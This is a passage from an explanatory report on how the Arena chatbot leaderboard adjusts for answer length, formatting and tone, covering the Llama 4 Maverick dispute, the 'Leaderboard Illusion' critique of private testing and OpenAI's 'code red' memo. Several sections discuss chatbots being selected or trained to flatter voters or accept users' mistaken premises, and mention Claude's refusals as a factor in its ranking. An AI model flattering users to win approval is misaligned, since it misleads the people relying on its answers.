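The small models fell furthest. Grok-2-mini dropped twelve places overall, and GPT-4o-mini went from a tie with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to seven places below it. Claude 3 Opus went from ten places behind GPT-4o-mini to one place ahead of it. LMSYS wrote that Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially along with the Claude models, but in its table Llama stayed sixth overall and gained only one place on hard prompts.

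The adjusted ranking was closer to what Anthropic's admirers had argued for. This is only weak support for the method, because LMSYS opened its post by asking why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. An adjustment meant to explain that complaint would have looked like a failure if the order had not changed. A correct prediction about something other than those ranks would be better evidence.

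Formatting affected some models' rankings more than its small coefficients suggest. Adjusting for length alone moved GPT-4o-mini from sixth place to eighth, and adjusting for formatting as well moved it to eleventh. A model's gain from a feature depends on how much voters reward the feature and how much more the model uses it than its rivals do, and GPT-4o-mini used lists often. Its rivals' scores were also close together, so losing a few points could drop it several places.

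Style control did not directly test the other explanation Lambert offered in Interconnects, Claude's refusals. None of the four features identifies a refusal, although LMSYS suggested adding one based on words associated with refusing. But refusals are usually short, so when a model refuses and loses, the regression attributes part of the loss to the answer's brevity and raises the model's estimated strength. Some of Claude's rise may therefore be compensation for refusing, which is a difference in content rather than style. LMSYS's figures do not show how much.

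### Length as a confounder

A confounder is a factor that affects both a supposed cause and its supposed effect, and so distorts the apparent link between them. Smokers are more likely than other people to carry lighters and to get lung cancer, so carrying a lighter seems to cause cancer until someone compares smokers only with other smokers. LMSYS called length and formatting confounders of a model's strength, and added that the definition is "to some extent up to our interpretation."

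Length does not fit the definition well. It has no influence on which model answers a question. The influence runs the other way, since the model determines the length and the length then affects the vote. Dubois and colleagues describe length as a mediator, meaning a step on the path from cause to effect. This changes how to read the adjusted ranking. Comparing smokers with smokers corrects a mistake about lighters, whereas comparing models at equal length answers a hypothetical question, namely how people would vote if the models all wrote equally long answers. People who choose a model get its usual length along with everything else. For someone who has to read the answers, extra length may be a cost that the vote did not record, or it may be the explanation they needed. (Researchers tested the method on French votes in 2026.)

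The length coefficient may itself be confounded. LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational. Longer answers may also tend to be better, and the regression does not measure the quality of the answers in each battle. The post gives the example of a reasoning question on which a model sets out its steps. This can make the answer both longer and better, so the votes it wins raise the length coefficient even if voters were rewarding the reasoning. The coefficient for lists had a similar problem, and it fell by almost three quarters once the regression included length. The length coefficient might also have fallen if LMSYS had been able to control for correctness.

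The 43-point figure probably combines a reward for length itself with a reward for content that takes more words, and the adjustment removes both. A developer's model could therefore fall in the adjusted ranking by giving a fuller, more useful answer, if that answer won fewer extra votes than the regression predicted from its length.

Dubois and colleagues showed how someone could exploit a length correction. They took a set of GPT-4's answers and cut each one to a few characters unless it was much better than the baseline's answer and about the same length. The altered set's raw win rate was 3.7%. A simple length correction raised it to 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to short length and predicted the results at equal length from the good answers left intact. Limiting how much the length term could explain lowered the figure to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw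 rate. The trick should work less well on Arena, which estimates one length coefficient from all battles, than on AlpacaEval, which estimates a separate coefficient for each model and so lets a developer's own answers determine the correction.

LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting. In such a trial, the platform could randomly show one model's answer either with its headers and bold text or as plain text, so any difference in wins would come from the formatting. Length is harder to test this way, because doubling an answer's length means either adding content or padding it. Angelopoulos told Latent Space later in 2024 that the statistical claim behind the adjustment holds under conditions that are "not always verifiable," and said the group still wanted to learn causal methods from colleagues at Berkeley. The coefficients that LMArena published in July 2025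 again came from ordinary votes. It is unclear whether Arena ever ran the trials.

The adjustment could influence developers only if they cared about the adjusted ranking, which visitors had to select in 2024. One of the Latent Space hosts had expected it to become the default, since length seemed the most obvious thing to control for. Angelopoulos replied that the team was still considering this, but that the change would mean imposing its own opinion on what should count. According to Huang and colleagues, Arena made the adjusted ranking its default view in May 2025. Until then, for about nine months after LMSYS had estimated the advantage of long answers, the ranking that visitors saw first did not correct for it. The adjusted ranking did not account for emoji or a friendly tone until 2025.

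## Llama 4 and the adjustment for tone, April 2025

In April 2025, visitors to Arena still saw the raw ranking first. A version of Llama 4 Maverick, a new language model from Meta, took second place in it. Meta lets anyone download and run its Llama models, but this version was not the one people could download.

### Two versions of Maverick

Meta announced Llama 4 on 5 April. In its launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), it claimed that Maverick had a best-in-class ratio of performance to cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena." The claim combined the low running cost of the model Meta was releasing with the score of a different version, and Meta did not explain how the two differed. Meta described Maverick's post-training at some length, including the difficulty of balancing conversation with reasoning and image understanding. It had found that training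 too heavily on sample answers, or on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, could make a model less accurate in reasoning, coding and mathematics, so it used both methods lightly. It did not say whether it trained the experimental version the same way.

Outside testers soon noticed that Maverick seemed much better on Arena than elsewhere. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, they found that the version on Arena differed from the released one and was "optimized for conversationality".

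By 8 April Arena had responded with a statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles and promised to add the released version to the ranking. It wrote that Meta's reading of its policy did not match what it expected of developers, and that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference." Arena did not accuse Meta of breaking a written rule, and heise online noted that the rules did not specifically forbid custom versions. Arena said it was updating its policies to prevent a repeat. When critics challenged its practices later that spring, it replied that it publishes only the score of the version a developer releases.

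The released version ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The drop from second place was large, but the scores were close together, so a modest loss of points could move a model down many places. The Decoder also noted that Qwen 2.5, an older model from China's Alibaba, ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

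Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, attributed reports of Llama 4's uneven quality to online services that were still setting the models up, and he denied that Meta had trained on test questions. He did not explain in either response why Meta had advertised the score of a version it was not releasing.

Yann LeCun was more direct in an interview with the Financial Times in January 2026, as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist. According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said the "results were fudged a little bit" and the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. He also said Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun was not a neutral witness, since he was leaving to found his own company and, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports,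 criticized Meta's AI operation more broadly. But his account fits the launch post, in which Meta attributed the Arena score to a separate version.

None of this shows how Meta made the experimental version, or whether it was aiming at Arena's voters in particular. Surge AI, a company with a competing leaderboard, wrote that Meta had tuned it "specifically to dominate the leaderboard," but its evidence was sample answers, not information from inside Meta. In one sample, the model answered the question "what time is it?" with bulleted options, bold text and emojis, though a model without a clock needs only one sentence to say it can't tell the time. Outside researchers later counted as many as 27 private variants that Meta had tested in Arena battles under code names in a single month before the launch, so the company could at least compare many versions.

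The episode is strong evidence that a large developer valued its rank enough to submit a model customized for human preference. It is weaker evidence that the competition made Meta's products worse, because Meta did not release the customized version for download. People who relied on the Arena score still lost out, because the model they got had a different style and ranked much lower.

### How the versions differed

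Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, measured how the two versions differed in style. They could no longer use the experimental version, so they took its answers from the battles Arena had published and had the released version answer the same prompts. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, and let it pick either, both or neither. The 40 traits ranged from using emojis to refusing to answer.

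For each trait, Findeis and colleagues calculated a number they call strength. Let p be the share of decided pairs (those in which Gemini picked just one answer) where it picked the experimental version. They use Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of how far agreement exceeds chance. Chance alone would give 50%, so

κ = (p − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 2p − 1

strength = κ × (decided pairs ÷ all pairs)

Strength is the share of all pairs in which the experimental version showed more of the trait, minus the share in which the released version did. It runs from −1 to 1. A strength of 0.97 means the experimental version showed more of the trait in at least 97% of pairs.

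| Trait | Strength in the experimental version, relative to the released one |
|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.96 |
| More enthusiastic tone | 0.95 |
| Engages more actively with the user | 0.95 |
| More personal pronouns (I, we, you) | 0.94 |
| Follows the requested output format more strictly | −0.14 |
| More formal language | −0.37 |
| More concise | −0.75 |

These numbers measure how consistent a difference was, not how large it was. An answer ten words longer than its rival would count as much as one five times as long. The numbers also depend on a language model's judgment, although Findeis and colleagues report that its choices agreed strongly with blind labels from two members of their team.

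Even with those limits, the two versions clearly had different styles. The experimental version was wordier and more excited on almost every prompt. There is less evidence that the change in style made the answers less accurate. Factual correctness was also on the list, but it was not among the five traits that the released version showed more of, and the weakest of those five had a strength of only −0.03. So Gemini did not judge the released version noticeably more accurate. But Gemini may have missed errors, and a bland correct answer and an excited one would count as equally correct.

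Findeis and colleagues also used this method to compare the answers voters chose with those they rejected in 10,000 English conversations from Arena, collected between June and August 2024. The traits most associated with winning were structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16), followed by factual correctness (0.11), examples (0.10) and confident statements (0.10). The verbosity figure means that the share of battles won by the more verbose answer was about 16 percentage points larger than the share won by the less verbose one. Correctness may have scored lower partly because the two answers were often equally correct, which pulls a trait's strength toward zero. The traits most associated with losing were concision, an avoidant tone and admitting uncertainty. The experimental version showed all three less often than the released one, though only concision differed by much.

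One would expect this pattern if Meta had chosen the experimental version for its results in battles. One would also expect it if Meta had trained that version on preference data and never looked at Arena, since paid raters favor longer answers too. Enthusiasm separated the two versions as sharply as length did, but it was not among the five traits most associated with winning in 2024, so the style comparison alone can't show whether it helped the model reach second place.

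### Adding tone to the regression

The same month, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reported that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones and examined whether this improved their ranks. Its correction, called sentiment control, extends style control to account for the number of emojis in each answer and a label for the answer's tone.

The researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash, an earlier Google model, assign the chatbot's side of each conversation one of five tones, from very negative to very positive. They told it to ignore the user's messages, so the labels cannot measure agreement with the user.

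Their examples show how loosely tone and accuracy are connected. In the "very positive" example, the question is which actor had a Doberman called Kirk. The model calls the question delightful, adds a string of emojis and names James Dean, along with anecdotes and a list of sources. The dog's name suggests the answer is William Shatner, who played Captain Kirk in *Star Trek*. In the "very negative" example, the question is when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. The model correctly replies that this never happened and that the question is nonsense.

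With all the variables in the regression together, length had a coefficient of 0.238, close to the 0.249 that LMSYS had found the year before. By the same conversion as before, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival gained about 41 points of Arena score. The coefficients were 0.029 for headers, 0.020 for lists and 0.014 for bold text. With tone, length and formatting held constant, emojis had a coefficient of −0.004, practically zero, so these votes don't support Surge AI's claim that emojis are among the easiest ways to climb the ranking.

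The researchers also ran the regression with only tone and emojis, leaving out length and formatting. They published a simpler count of how often answers with one tone beat answers with another, regardless of which models wrote them.

| Tone of the answer | Share of wins against neutral answers | Coefficient with length and formatting | Coefficient without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 63.7% | 0.029 | 0.042 |
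| Positive | 58.6% | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral | | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative | 36.1% | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative | 54.0% | −0.003 | 0.001 |

Cheerful answers usually beat neutral ones, and mildly negative answers usually lost. But very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and negative ones 65% of the time. The post does not explain this. Some users may want harshness, for example when they ask a model to insult them, or voters may like a blunt correction when it is right. If few answers were very negative, the result could also be noise.

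### Why the raw gap is so much larger

If very positive answers win 63.7% of their battles with neutral ones, the odds are 1.76 to 1, which corresponds to a lead of 98 points of Arena score. The regression gives a lead of only roughly 9 points, or a 51% chance of winning an otherwise even battle. Every answer has exactly one tone label, so the effect of a very positive tone relative to a neutral one is the difference between their coefficients. That difference is 0.029 + 0.026, or about 0.054 using unrounded coefficients.

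This calculation treats a change of label as one full unit. LMArena's post does not state whether the researchers rescaled the tone labels by their standard deviations, as LMSYS had done with length. If they did, the effect of switching tone could be two or three times larger, still far below 98 points.

Most of the gap probably comes from differences between the models. Suppose a strong new model is cheerful in 80% of its answers and a weak old one in 20%, and the new model wins 70% of their battles regardless of tone. When one answer is cheerful and the other neutral, the new model wrote the cheerful one in 64 out of every 68 battles, so cheerful answers win about 68% of the time. A simple count of wins by tone would make cheerfulness look valuable even though it has no effect. The regression compares the same model's cheerful and neutral answers against the same rival. The new model wins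 70% of the time with either, so the regression correctly gives tone a coefficient of zero.

Length and formatting explain a smaller part of the apparent advantage. Very positive answers may also be longer and contain more bold text, and the raw count includes any votes those features win. When the researchers left length and formatting out of the regression, the difference between very positive and neutral answers rose from about 9 points to about 15. On the same assumption about units, accounting for which models were competing cut the advantage from 98 points to 15, and accounting for length and formatting cut it further to 9.

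The small coefficients may still understate the effect of tone on votes. Gemini gave one label to a whole conversation, and any mistakes it made would tend to pull the coefficients toward zero, because some of the answers counted as cheerful would not be cheerful. An average can also hide opposite effects, since a voter planning a party may enjoy an enthusiastic answer that would irritate somebody debugging code. LMArena acknowledged that the coefficients might instead overstate the effect if positive tone and answer quality go together for reasons the regression does not capture. Some votes that were due to quality would then be attributed to tone.

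LMArena still reported that Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and the experimental Maverick fell when it controlled for sentiment, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose. That ranking also adjusted for length and formatting, so tone explained only part of the movement, probably a small part given the coefficients.

### A new default ranking

The Decoder found that the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth, with a score of 1307, when style control was turned on. But visitors still had to turn it on themselves, and Meta had quoted the unadjusted score.

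Huang and colleagues date the change of default to May 2025, a month after the Llama 4 dispute. Arena's team had already been considering it, so the dispute may have hastened the change or merely preceded it. From then on, developers could expect the ranking most people looked at to remove roughly the average advantage that longer answers had with voters.

Style control, the new default, would not have prevented Arena's embarrassment over Maverick. The experimental version would still have placed fifth, a good result for a model that anyone could supposedly download, and far above the 32nd place of the version that was actually released. If the two versions had differed only in length and formatting, and style control had fully removed the effect of those differences, their adjusted scores would have been about the same. The Decoder gives only the raw rank of the released version, which would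 probably have risen with style control because its answers were shorter. Unless it rose nearly thirty places, the experimental version had some other advantage with voters, perhaps better content, a more engaging manner or a greater willingness to please.

In April 2025 LMArena promised to add sentiment control to all categories of the leaderboard soon, but tone does not appear to have become part of the default adjustment. When Huang and colleagues modelled their own leaderboard on Arena's in the autumn of 2026, the style control they copied had only the four features of 2024, none of which measures tone. This evidence is indirect, since they were describing their own method and might have left something out. If the default does omit tone, a developer can still gain votes with a warmer tone, though LMArena estimates that this gain is much smaller than the one developers used to get from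 length.

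## The dispute over private testing, 2025

In March 2025, while Meta was testing its private variants, researchers at Cohere were collecting Arena battles to identify the companies behind the code names. They published the results in April as *The Leaderboard Illusion*, with co-authors from Princeton, Stanford, MIT and other institutions. They accused Arena of letting a few large companies test many versions of a model, publish only the best score and collect far more battle data than their competitors. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of these claims but promises some rule changes.

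Cohere competes on Arena, and its researchers acknowledged their interest in the outcome. In 2024 they noticed that Cohere's downloadable model Aya Expanse seemed to get fewer battles than proprietary models. They asked Arena why that November and learned that some developers were testing several variants privately. The computer scientist Reiter (2025) accepted their finding that large vendors were gaming the ranking, but still considered Arena one of the best leaderboards for language models because it is well designed and measures things people care about.

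### Who tested in private

Between January and March 2025, the researchers ran a script that collected 5,864 battles, about 150 a day, and asked both models in each battle who had trained them. Arena discards such battles, so the audit should not have affected the ranking. If a code-named model kept answering "Llama, trained by Meta", the researchers counted it as Meta's. They attributed 64 private models to ten organizations this way and could not identify the developers of another 14.

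"The Leaderboard Illusion" reported 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon on Arena's main ranking. Meta had 16 more on the separate ranking for questions about images. Reka, a small startup, had one, and no academic lab had any.

A model's answer about who made it is unreliable evidence of its origin. Some of Arena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT, and a model that another company had built on Llama might name Meta. The attribution of seven of Meta's 27 variants also rests on between one and four answers each. Without those seven, Meta would still have had twice as many variants as Google, and Arena did not dispute the count in its reply. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS later accepted the paper, and the abstract for that version keeps the figure of 27 but attributes it to "one provider" rather than to Meta.

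The researchers called private testing an undisclosed privilege. LMArena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models on 1 March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as LMArena had capacity for. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. This is a good answer to the charge that LMArena turned smaller companies away. But LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every developer may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy did not, and that a small lab could have read it without learning of the option.

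### Gains from luck

Suppose a developer submits ten equally good variants, and each score has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 10 points. Some variants will get more favorable votes by chance. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top variant's score will be about 15 points too high. That lead implies only a 52% chance of beating an equally good rival, but Arena's top models are so close in score that 15 points could make a difference of several ranks.

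The Cohere team's main simulation gave a much larger gain. It drew the variants' scores from a bell curve centered on 1200, kept the highest, and repeated this 100 times for each number of variants from 1 to 50. The researchers reported a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one passage, but 50 points for twenty in an appendix. These figures cannot come from the same curve, because the first requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27.

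Arena's technical objection, *Feedback on Figure 7*, starts from this weakness. The simulation contains no votes and no Bradley–Terry model, so the standard deviation the researchers chose determines the result. Arena's team ran its own simulation of identical variants, starting from real battle data, and reported that the best of 50 gained about 11 points after 3,000 votes.

In the appendix, the Cohere team also analyzed identical variants. Against equally strong opponents, a score based on n votes has a standard error of about 347/√n points, which is 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. The researchers multiplied this by √(2 ln N), where N is the number of variants, and got 17.7 points for 50 variants. This approximation is too high. For the ten variants in the example above, it gives 21 points instead of 15, and for 50 variants the more exact figure is about 14. The two sides therefore differ by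 only a few points on identical variants.

They also agree that this gain shrinks as votes accumulate. Suppose a variant's score is 14 points too high after 3,000 votes, and Arena pools these with the votes it collects after release. The new votes have no selection bias, so 3,000 of them would cut the error to about 7 points, and 27,000 would cut it to between 1 and 2.

Cohere also tried the experiment on Arena itself. It submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model that handles images and text, without telling Arena that they were the same. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena objected that the researchers had left out the confidence intervals Arena had supplied, which were ±27 points for the first copy and roughly ±20 for the second, whose score LMArena gives as 1054. If these are the usual 95% intervals, two identical models would differ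 by about 14 points on average by chance alone. The experiment therefore reveals no fault in Arena's scoring, but it does confirm that a developer allowed to keep the better of two scores can benefit from chance.

A few votes can also change which model ranks first on Arena. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the most influential votes in an Arena dataset and found that removing 0.003% of the dataset's votes changed the top-ranked model. However, the two models that swapped places were both versions of GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. Other researchers have found that people could deliberately shift rankings with their votes. Arena tries to limit this risk with bot protection, caps on voting and checks for suspicious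 patterns.

### Gains from real differences

Developers usually test versions with different training data or settings, and voters really do prefer some of them. In a second live test, Cohere submitted two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B that its own tests had rated about equally promising. One scored 1097 and the other 1059, with nine models in between. The researchers gave no confidence intervals and described the two numbers as "the extreme ends" of the scores obtained, so the typical gap may have been smaller.

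When variants differ, part of the winner's lead is real and part is luck. Let σ be the standard deviation of the variants' true scores and e the standard error of measurement. With ten variants,

expected lead of the winner over the average variant = 1.54 × √(σ² + e²)

share of that lead that is real = σ² ÷ (σ² + e²)

Both formulas assume bell curves. With a standard error of 10 points, they give the following results.

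| Standard deviation of the variants' true scores | Winner's expected lead | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical variants) | 15 points | 0 | 15 |
| 10 points | 22 points | 11 | 11 |
| 30 points | 49 points | 44 | 5 |

Collecting more votes removes the part of the gain that comes from noise in the ratings, but not the part that comes from real differences between a developer's variants. The Cohere team treats the whole gain as selection bias and stresses that it "does not vanish". If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and a developer tests 50 variants, the team's formula gives a gain of about 56 points. The team also simulated two families of models, and the weaker family ranked higher because its developer tested several variants while the stronger family's developer submitted only one.

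*Feedback on Figure 7* responds that this argument confuses chance with choosing between models, since "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job." LMArena added that any sizeable gain must come from a substantially better model. LMArena is right on the narrow statistical point. If a developer releases the variant it tested, the score correctly describes how voters respond to that model, however many others the developer discarded. The comparison can still be unfair, because a rival that tested only one variant had less chance to find a popular one. The score also misleads users if they receive a different version, as they did with Llama 4.

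However, "better" means only that the variant wins more battles. If ten variants are equally accurate but differ in length, warmth or readiness to agree, choosing the one with the highest score selects the style that voters like, and collecting more votes makes that choice more reliable. When a flattering variant wins extra votes, Arena has measured its appeal correctly, so its score won't later fall the way a lucky one would, and correcting for selection bias won't remove its advantage.

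This kind of selection can also favor flattering models without the developer intending it, because a developer can pick the winner without knowing why it won. Some traits that help a model win may be easy to notice, such as answers three times as long, but a slightly greater willingness to accept a user's mistaken premise is hard to notice.

Private testing favors a trait more strongly the more points it adds. Suppose five of the ten variants agree with users more readily and gain 4 points from doing so, which was the earlier rough estimate for a trait that matters in one battle in ten. With a standard error of 10 points and no other differences, one of those five would finish first about two times in three, compared with one in two if agreement added nothing. If the trait added 40 points, as greater length did on the raw ranking, a variant with it would finish first almost every time. A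 single round of private testing therefore selects only weakly for agreement, but the effect could build up if a developer repeated the process for each release and started from the previous winner.

The Cohere researchers note that developers usually choose a final model by weighing results from many tests, and that a clear lead on Arena can tip the decision. Because Arena does not publish the scores of discarded variants, outsiders cannot tell how often this has happened, or whether the winners flattered users more than the variants they beat. Arena's team saw no problem in principle, writing that if testing and data help models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing," according to The Decoder.

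### Unequal shares of the data

Private variants also give developers data, because a developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt sent to the model. A developer whose model runs elsewhere could request only 20% of the data from that model's battles. When Cohere went from one private variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

The researchers estimated from the number of battles each model had played that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. Another 29.7% went to 83 models, such as Llama, that anyone can download but whose licenses restrict their use. The 41 models with fully open licenses received 8.9%.

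LMArena objected that an earlier figure of 8.8% for open models left out models like Llama and Google's Gemma. It calculated the share as 40.9% from its own statistics. In the revised paper, the two kinds of open model add up to 38.6%, so most of the disagreement was about which models to call open. Neither side's figures change the finding that two companies received about two-fifths of the data.

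The researchers also compared how often individual models appeared. One Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in 34% of the battles collected on its busiest day, while the highest share for any model from Allen AI, a nonprofit research institute, was 3.4%. These are peaks in daily samples of 100 to 175 battles, so they exaggerate the usual difference. The OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, peaked on 28 February, one day after the release date in its name.

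Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience. According to its published policy, the regression reweights battles so that unequal appearances don't bias the scores. The reweighting protects the ranking, but the largest companies still get the most prompts to learn from.

Those prompts are useful partly because some of them recur. Among 197,217 single-question conversations sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025, an average of 20% each month were duplicates. Of the December prompts, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. A developer with a large sample of one month's prompts therefore already has some of the next month's.

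### Training on Arena's data

To estimate how much Arena data helps, the Cohere team trained three copies of a small language model for the same number of steps. The first copy's training examples included no Arena data, the second's were 30% Arena battles, and the third's were 70%. The remaining examples came from Cohere's own collection, which covered following instructions, mathematics, code and many languages. The researchers then tested the models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts from Arena visitors. GPT-4o chose between each model's answers and those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

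| Share of Arena examples in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, giving the paper its headline gain of 112%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an automated judge and no human votes, so the experiment does not show a 112% gain on Arena. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with those from human votes. That correlation applies to models in general and may not hold for one trained on examples that closely resemble the test. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the improvement against Llama would equal about 200 points of Arena score. A gain that large from human voters would be surprising, and automated judges have favored long answers more than people do.

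The researchers took the flat MMLU results as a sign that the model had adapted to Arena without improving in general. This evidence is thin because MMLU barely reflects improvements in conversation, so the model could have become more helpful without scoring higher. To separate general improvement from adaptation to Arena's voters, the team would have needed to test the model on conversations from another source, with judges who checked the answers. The team also did not measure flattery, which researchers later tested directly by having AI agents train models on votes.

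### Models that stopped appearing

Arena's software listed 47 models as retired, but the researchers found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, averaging 10 or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025. They called these models silently deprecated. Silent deprecation affected 80% of proprietary models and 87% to 89% of open ones, a much smaller gap than the one in data shares.

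A model's score can go out of date after the model is removed, because the mix of questions changes. Russian prompts, for example, grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. If a model that is good at Russian was removed early, its score would never reflect that skill. The researchers illustrated the problem by simulating four models on two kinds of task. When one model was removed before the second kind became common, the order of all four changed. But they had given that model extreme swings in ability. For example, it lost to one rival 90% of the time on the first kind of task and beat it 80% of the time on the second. The simulation therefore shows only that such reversals are possible.

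In its reply, Arena did not dispute the number of missing models. It promised to mark retired models explicitly and explain more clearly how it chooses which models to retire.

### What Arena changed

The Cohere team had asked Arena to publish every private score permanently, cap the number of private variants (the team suggested three at a time), retire open and proprietary models in equal proportions, choose battles mainly to reduce uncertainty in the scores, and list every retired model.

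In its leaderboard policy of 8 September 2025, LMArena (2025) adopted the list of retired models. It also stated that all developers may test multiple variants, with no fixed cap. It made only a partial concession on how it chooses battles. A model's chance of appearing rises with the uncertainty of its score, but also with the score itself, and at least 20% of battles must be between public models.

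Arena also added a safeguard against lucky scores. Previously, it announced a privately tested model's score once the model had 2,000 votes, including those from before release. In its reply to the paper, it offered to label a score provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. Under the September policy, Arena marks the score of any anonymously tested model as preliminary until the model has "enough" votes from after its release, but the policy doesn't specify a number.

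Arena did not adopt the first of the five requests. Under the September policy, it still shares a private variant's results only with the developer and then removes the variant. The Cohere-led team of Singh, Nan and colleagues kept private testing and the choice of scores as the first finding in their NeurIPS slides. The policy also provides for Arena to give developers the conversations from these tests to help them improve their models, so each variant a company submits can supply training material for the next.

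## Leaderboard rank as a business goal, 2025 and 2026

Private variants and large amounts of battle data are most useful to a company that wants to rank high. There is good evidence that several developers do, though some of it comes from public statements and some from unnamed employees in press reports.

At a company event in May 2025, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory, introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro by announcing that it ranked first across Arena's leaderboards. ZDNet Korea reported this in a summary of a paper by Sam Hind, a researcher at the University of Manchester. Hind argues that large developers now emphasize their rank on voting sites more than technical performance when they launch a model. He compares preference votes to newspaper circulation and television ratings, which measure how much attention an industry is getting, and warns that small changes in rank can be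 mistaken for meaningful progress. Hassabis's announcement shows that Google considered the rank worth advertising. It doesn't show that Google trained the model to win votes, because a company that simply had the best model would have announced the same thing.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in a remark that Surge AI quotes that teams had given Arena scores different amounts of weight in their decisions, and that they were "not getting better models overall but better LM Arena models." He named no team and gave no measurements in the quoted passage. He guessed that such models might use a lot of nested lists, bullet points and emoji. In Arena's own regression, lists had only a small advantage and emoji had none, so he may have been right about the pressure to raise Arena scores but wrong about some of the features that raise them.

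The reports about xAI concern a narrower ranking, on which visitors ask two unnamed models to build a website and vote for the better result, as Epoch AI explains in *Text Arena (Coding)*. According to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, Business Insider reported in July 2025 that contractors were working on projects meant to raise the rank of xAI's Grok 3. The contractors allegedly worked through Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, on prompts that resembled the ranking's tasks. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, called this kind of data collection a normal part of developing a model. Sara Hooker, a Cohere researcher who co-wrote *The Leaderboard Illusion*, disagreed. Examples that copy one ranking's tasks will probably raise a model's rank there more than they improve its programming in general, although Angelopoulos is right that every developer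 pays people for coding examples.

### OpenAI's memo

In early December 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red", the company's highest level of internal urgency, in a memo to employees. *Sam Altman orders "code red" for ChatGPT* (Jacobs, 2025) summarizes the Wall Street Journal's first report on the memo. Altman wanted ChatGPT to be more personal, faster, more reliable and able to handle a wider range of questions. To free up staff, he postponed work on advertising, a personal assistant, and agents for health and shopping.

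The following week, a second Journal report, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), described how Altman wanted to improve the chatbot. He asked for "better use of user signals", which include one-click feedback from users as opposed to evaluations by professionals. He described this as the way to achieve the company's top priority, improving its models, and gave an example: "we should be at the top of things like LM arena." The memo's reference to Arena appears in the full report, which the blogger Jonathan Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

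Surge AI quotes only the last part and presents the rank itself as OpenAI's top priority. In the Journal's version, the rank is an example of what better use of the data should achieve. That version is weaker, but it is still a written instruction from a chief executive to aim for first place. Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI on Arena the month before.

The Journal quoted the memo, but its account of Arena's importance inside OpenAI comes from unnamed sources. They said the company paid close attention to the ranking. They also described a training method known internally as LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization." ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side, millions of times a day, and OpenAI used their choices to train GPT-4o. Arena's visitors perform nearly the same task, so a model trained this way should do well in Arena battles even if nobody at OpenAI had Arena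 in mind.

According to people who worked on the model, early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on these signals improved little on internal tests of subjects such as science and reasoning. Yet an anonymous version did far better on Arena than OpenAI expected. If this is accurate, it is some of the most direct evidence that a model can win more votes without a matching gain in ability. But the internal tests left out much of what people use chatbots for. GPT-4o may have become better at drafting emails, a task for which the Journal found the slower reasoning models less suitable.

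An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company sees no conflict between popularity and research, and that it balances user feedback with expert review and safety testing. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, described the code red as "a way of forcing company focus" in Fortune's *What OpenAI's code red will accomplish* (2025). Neither statement addresses the goal of ranking first.

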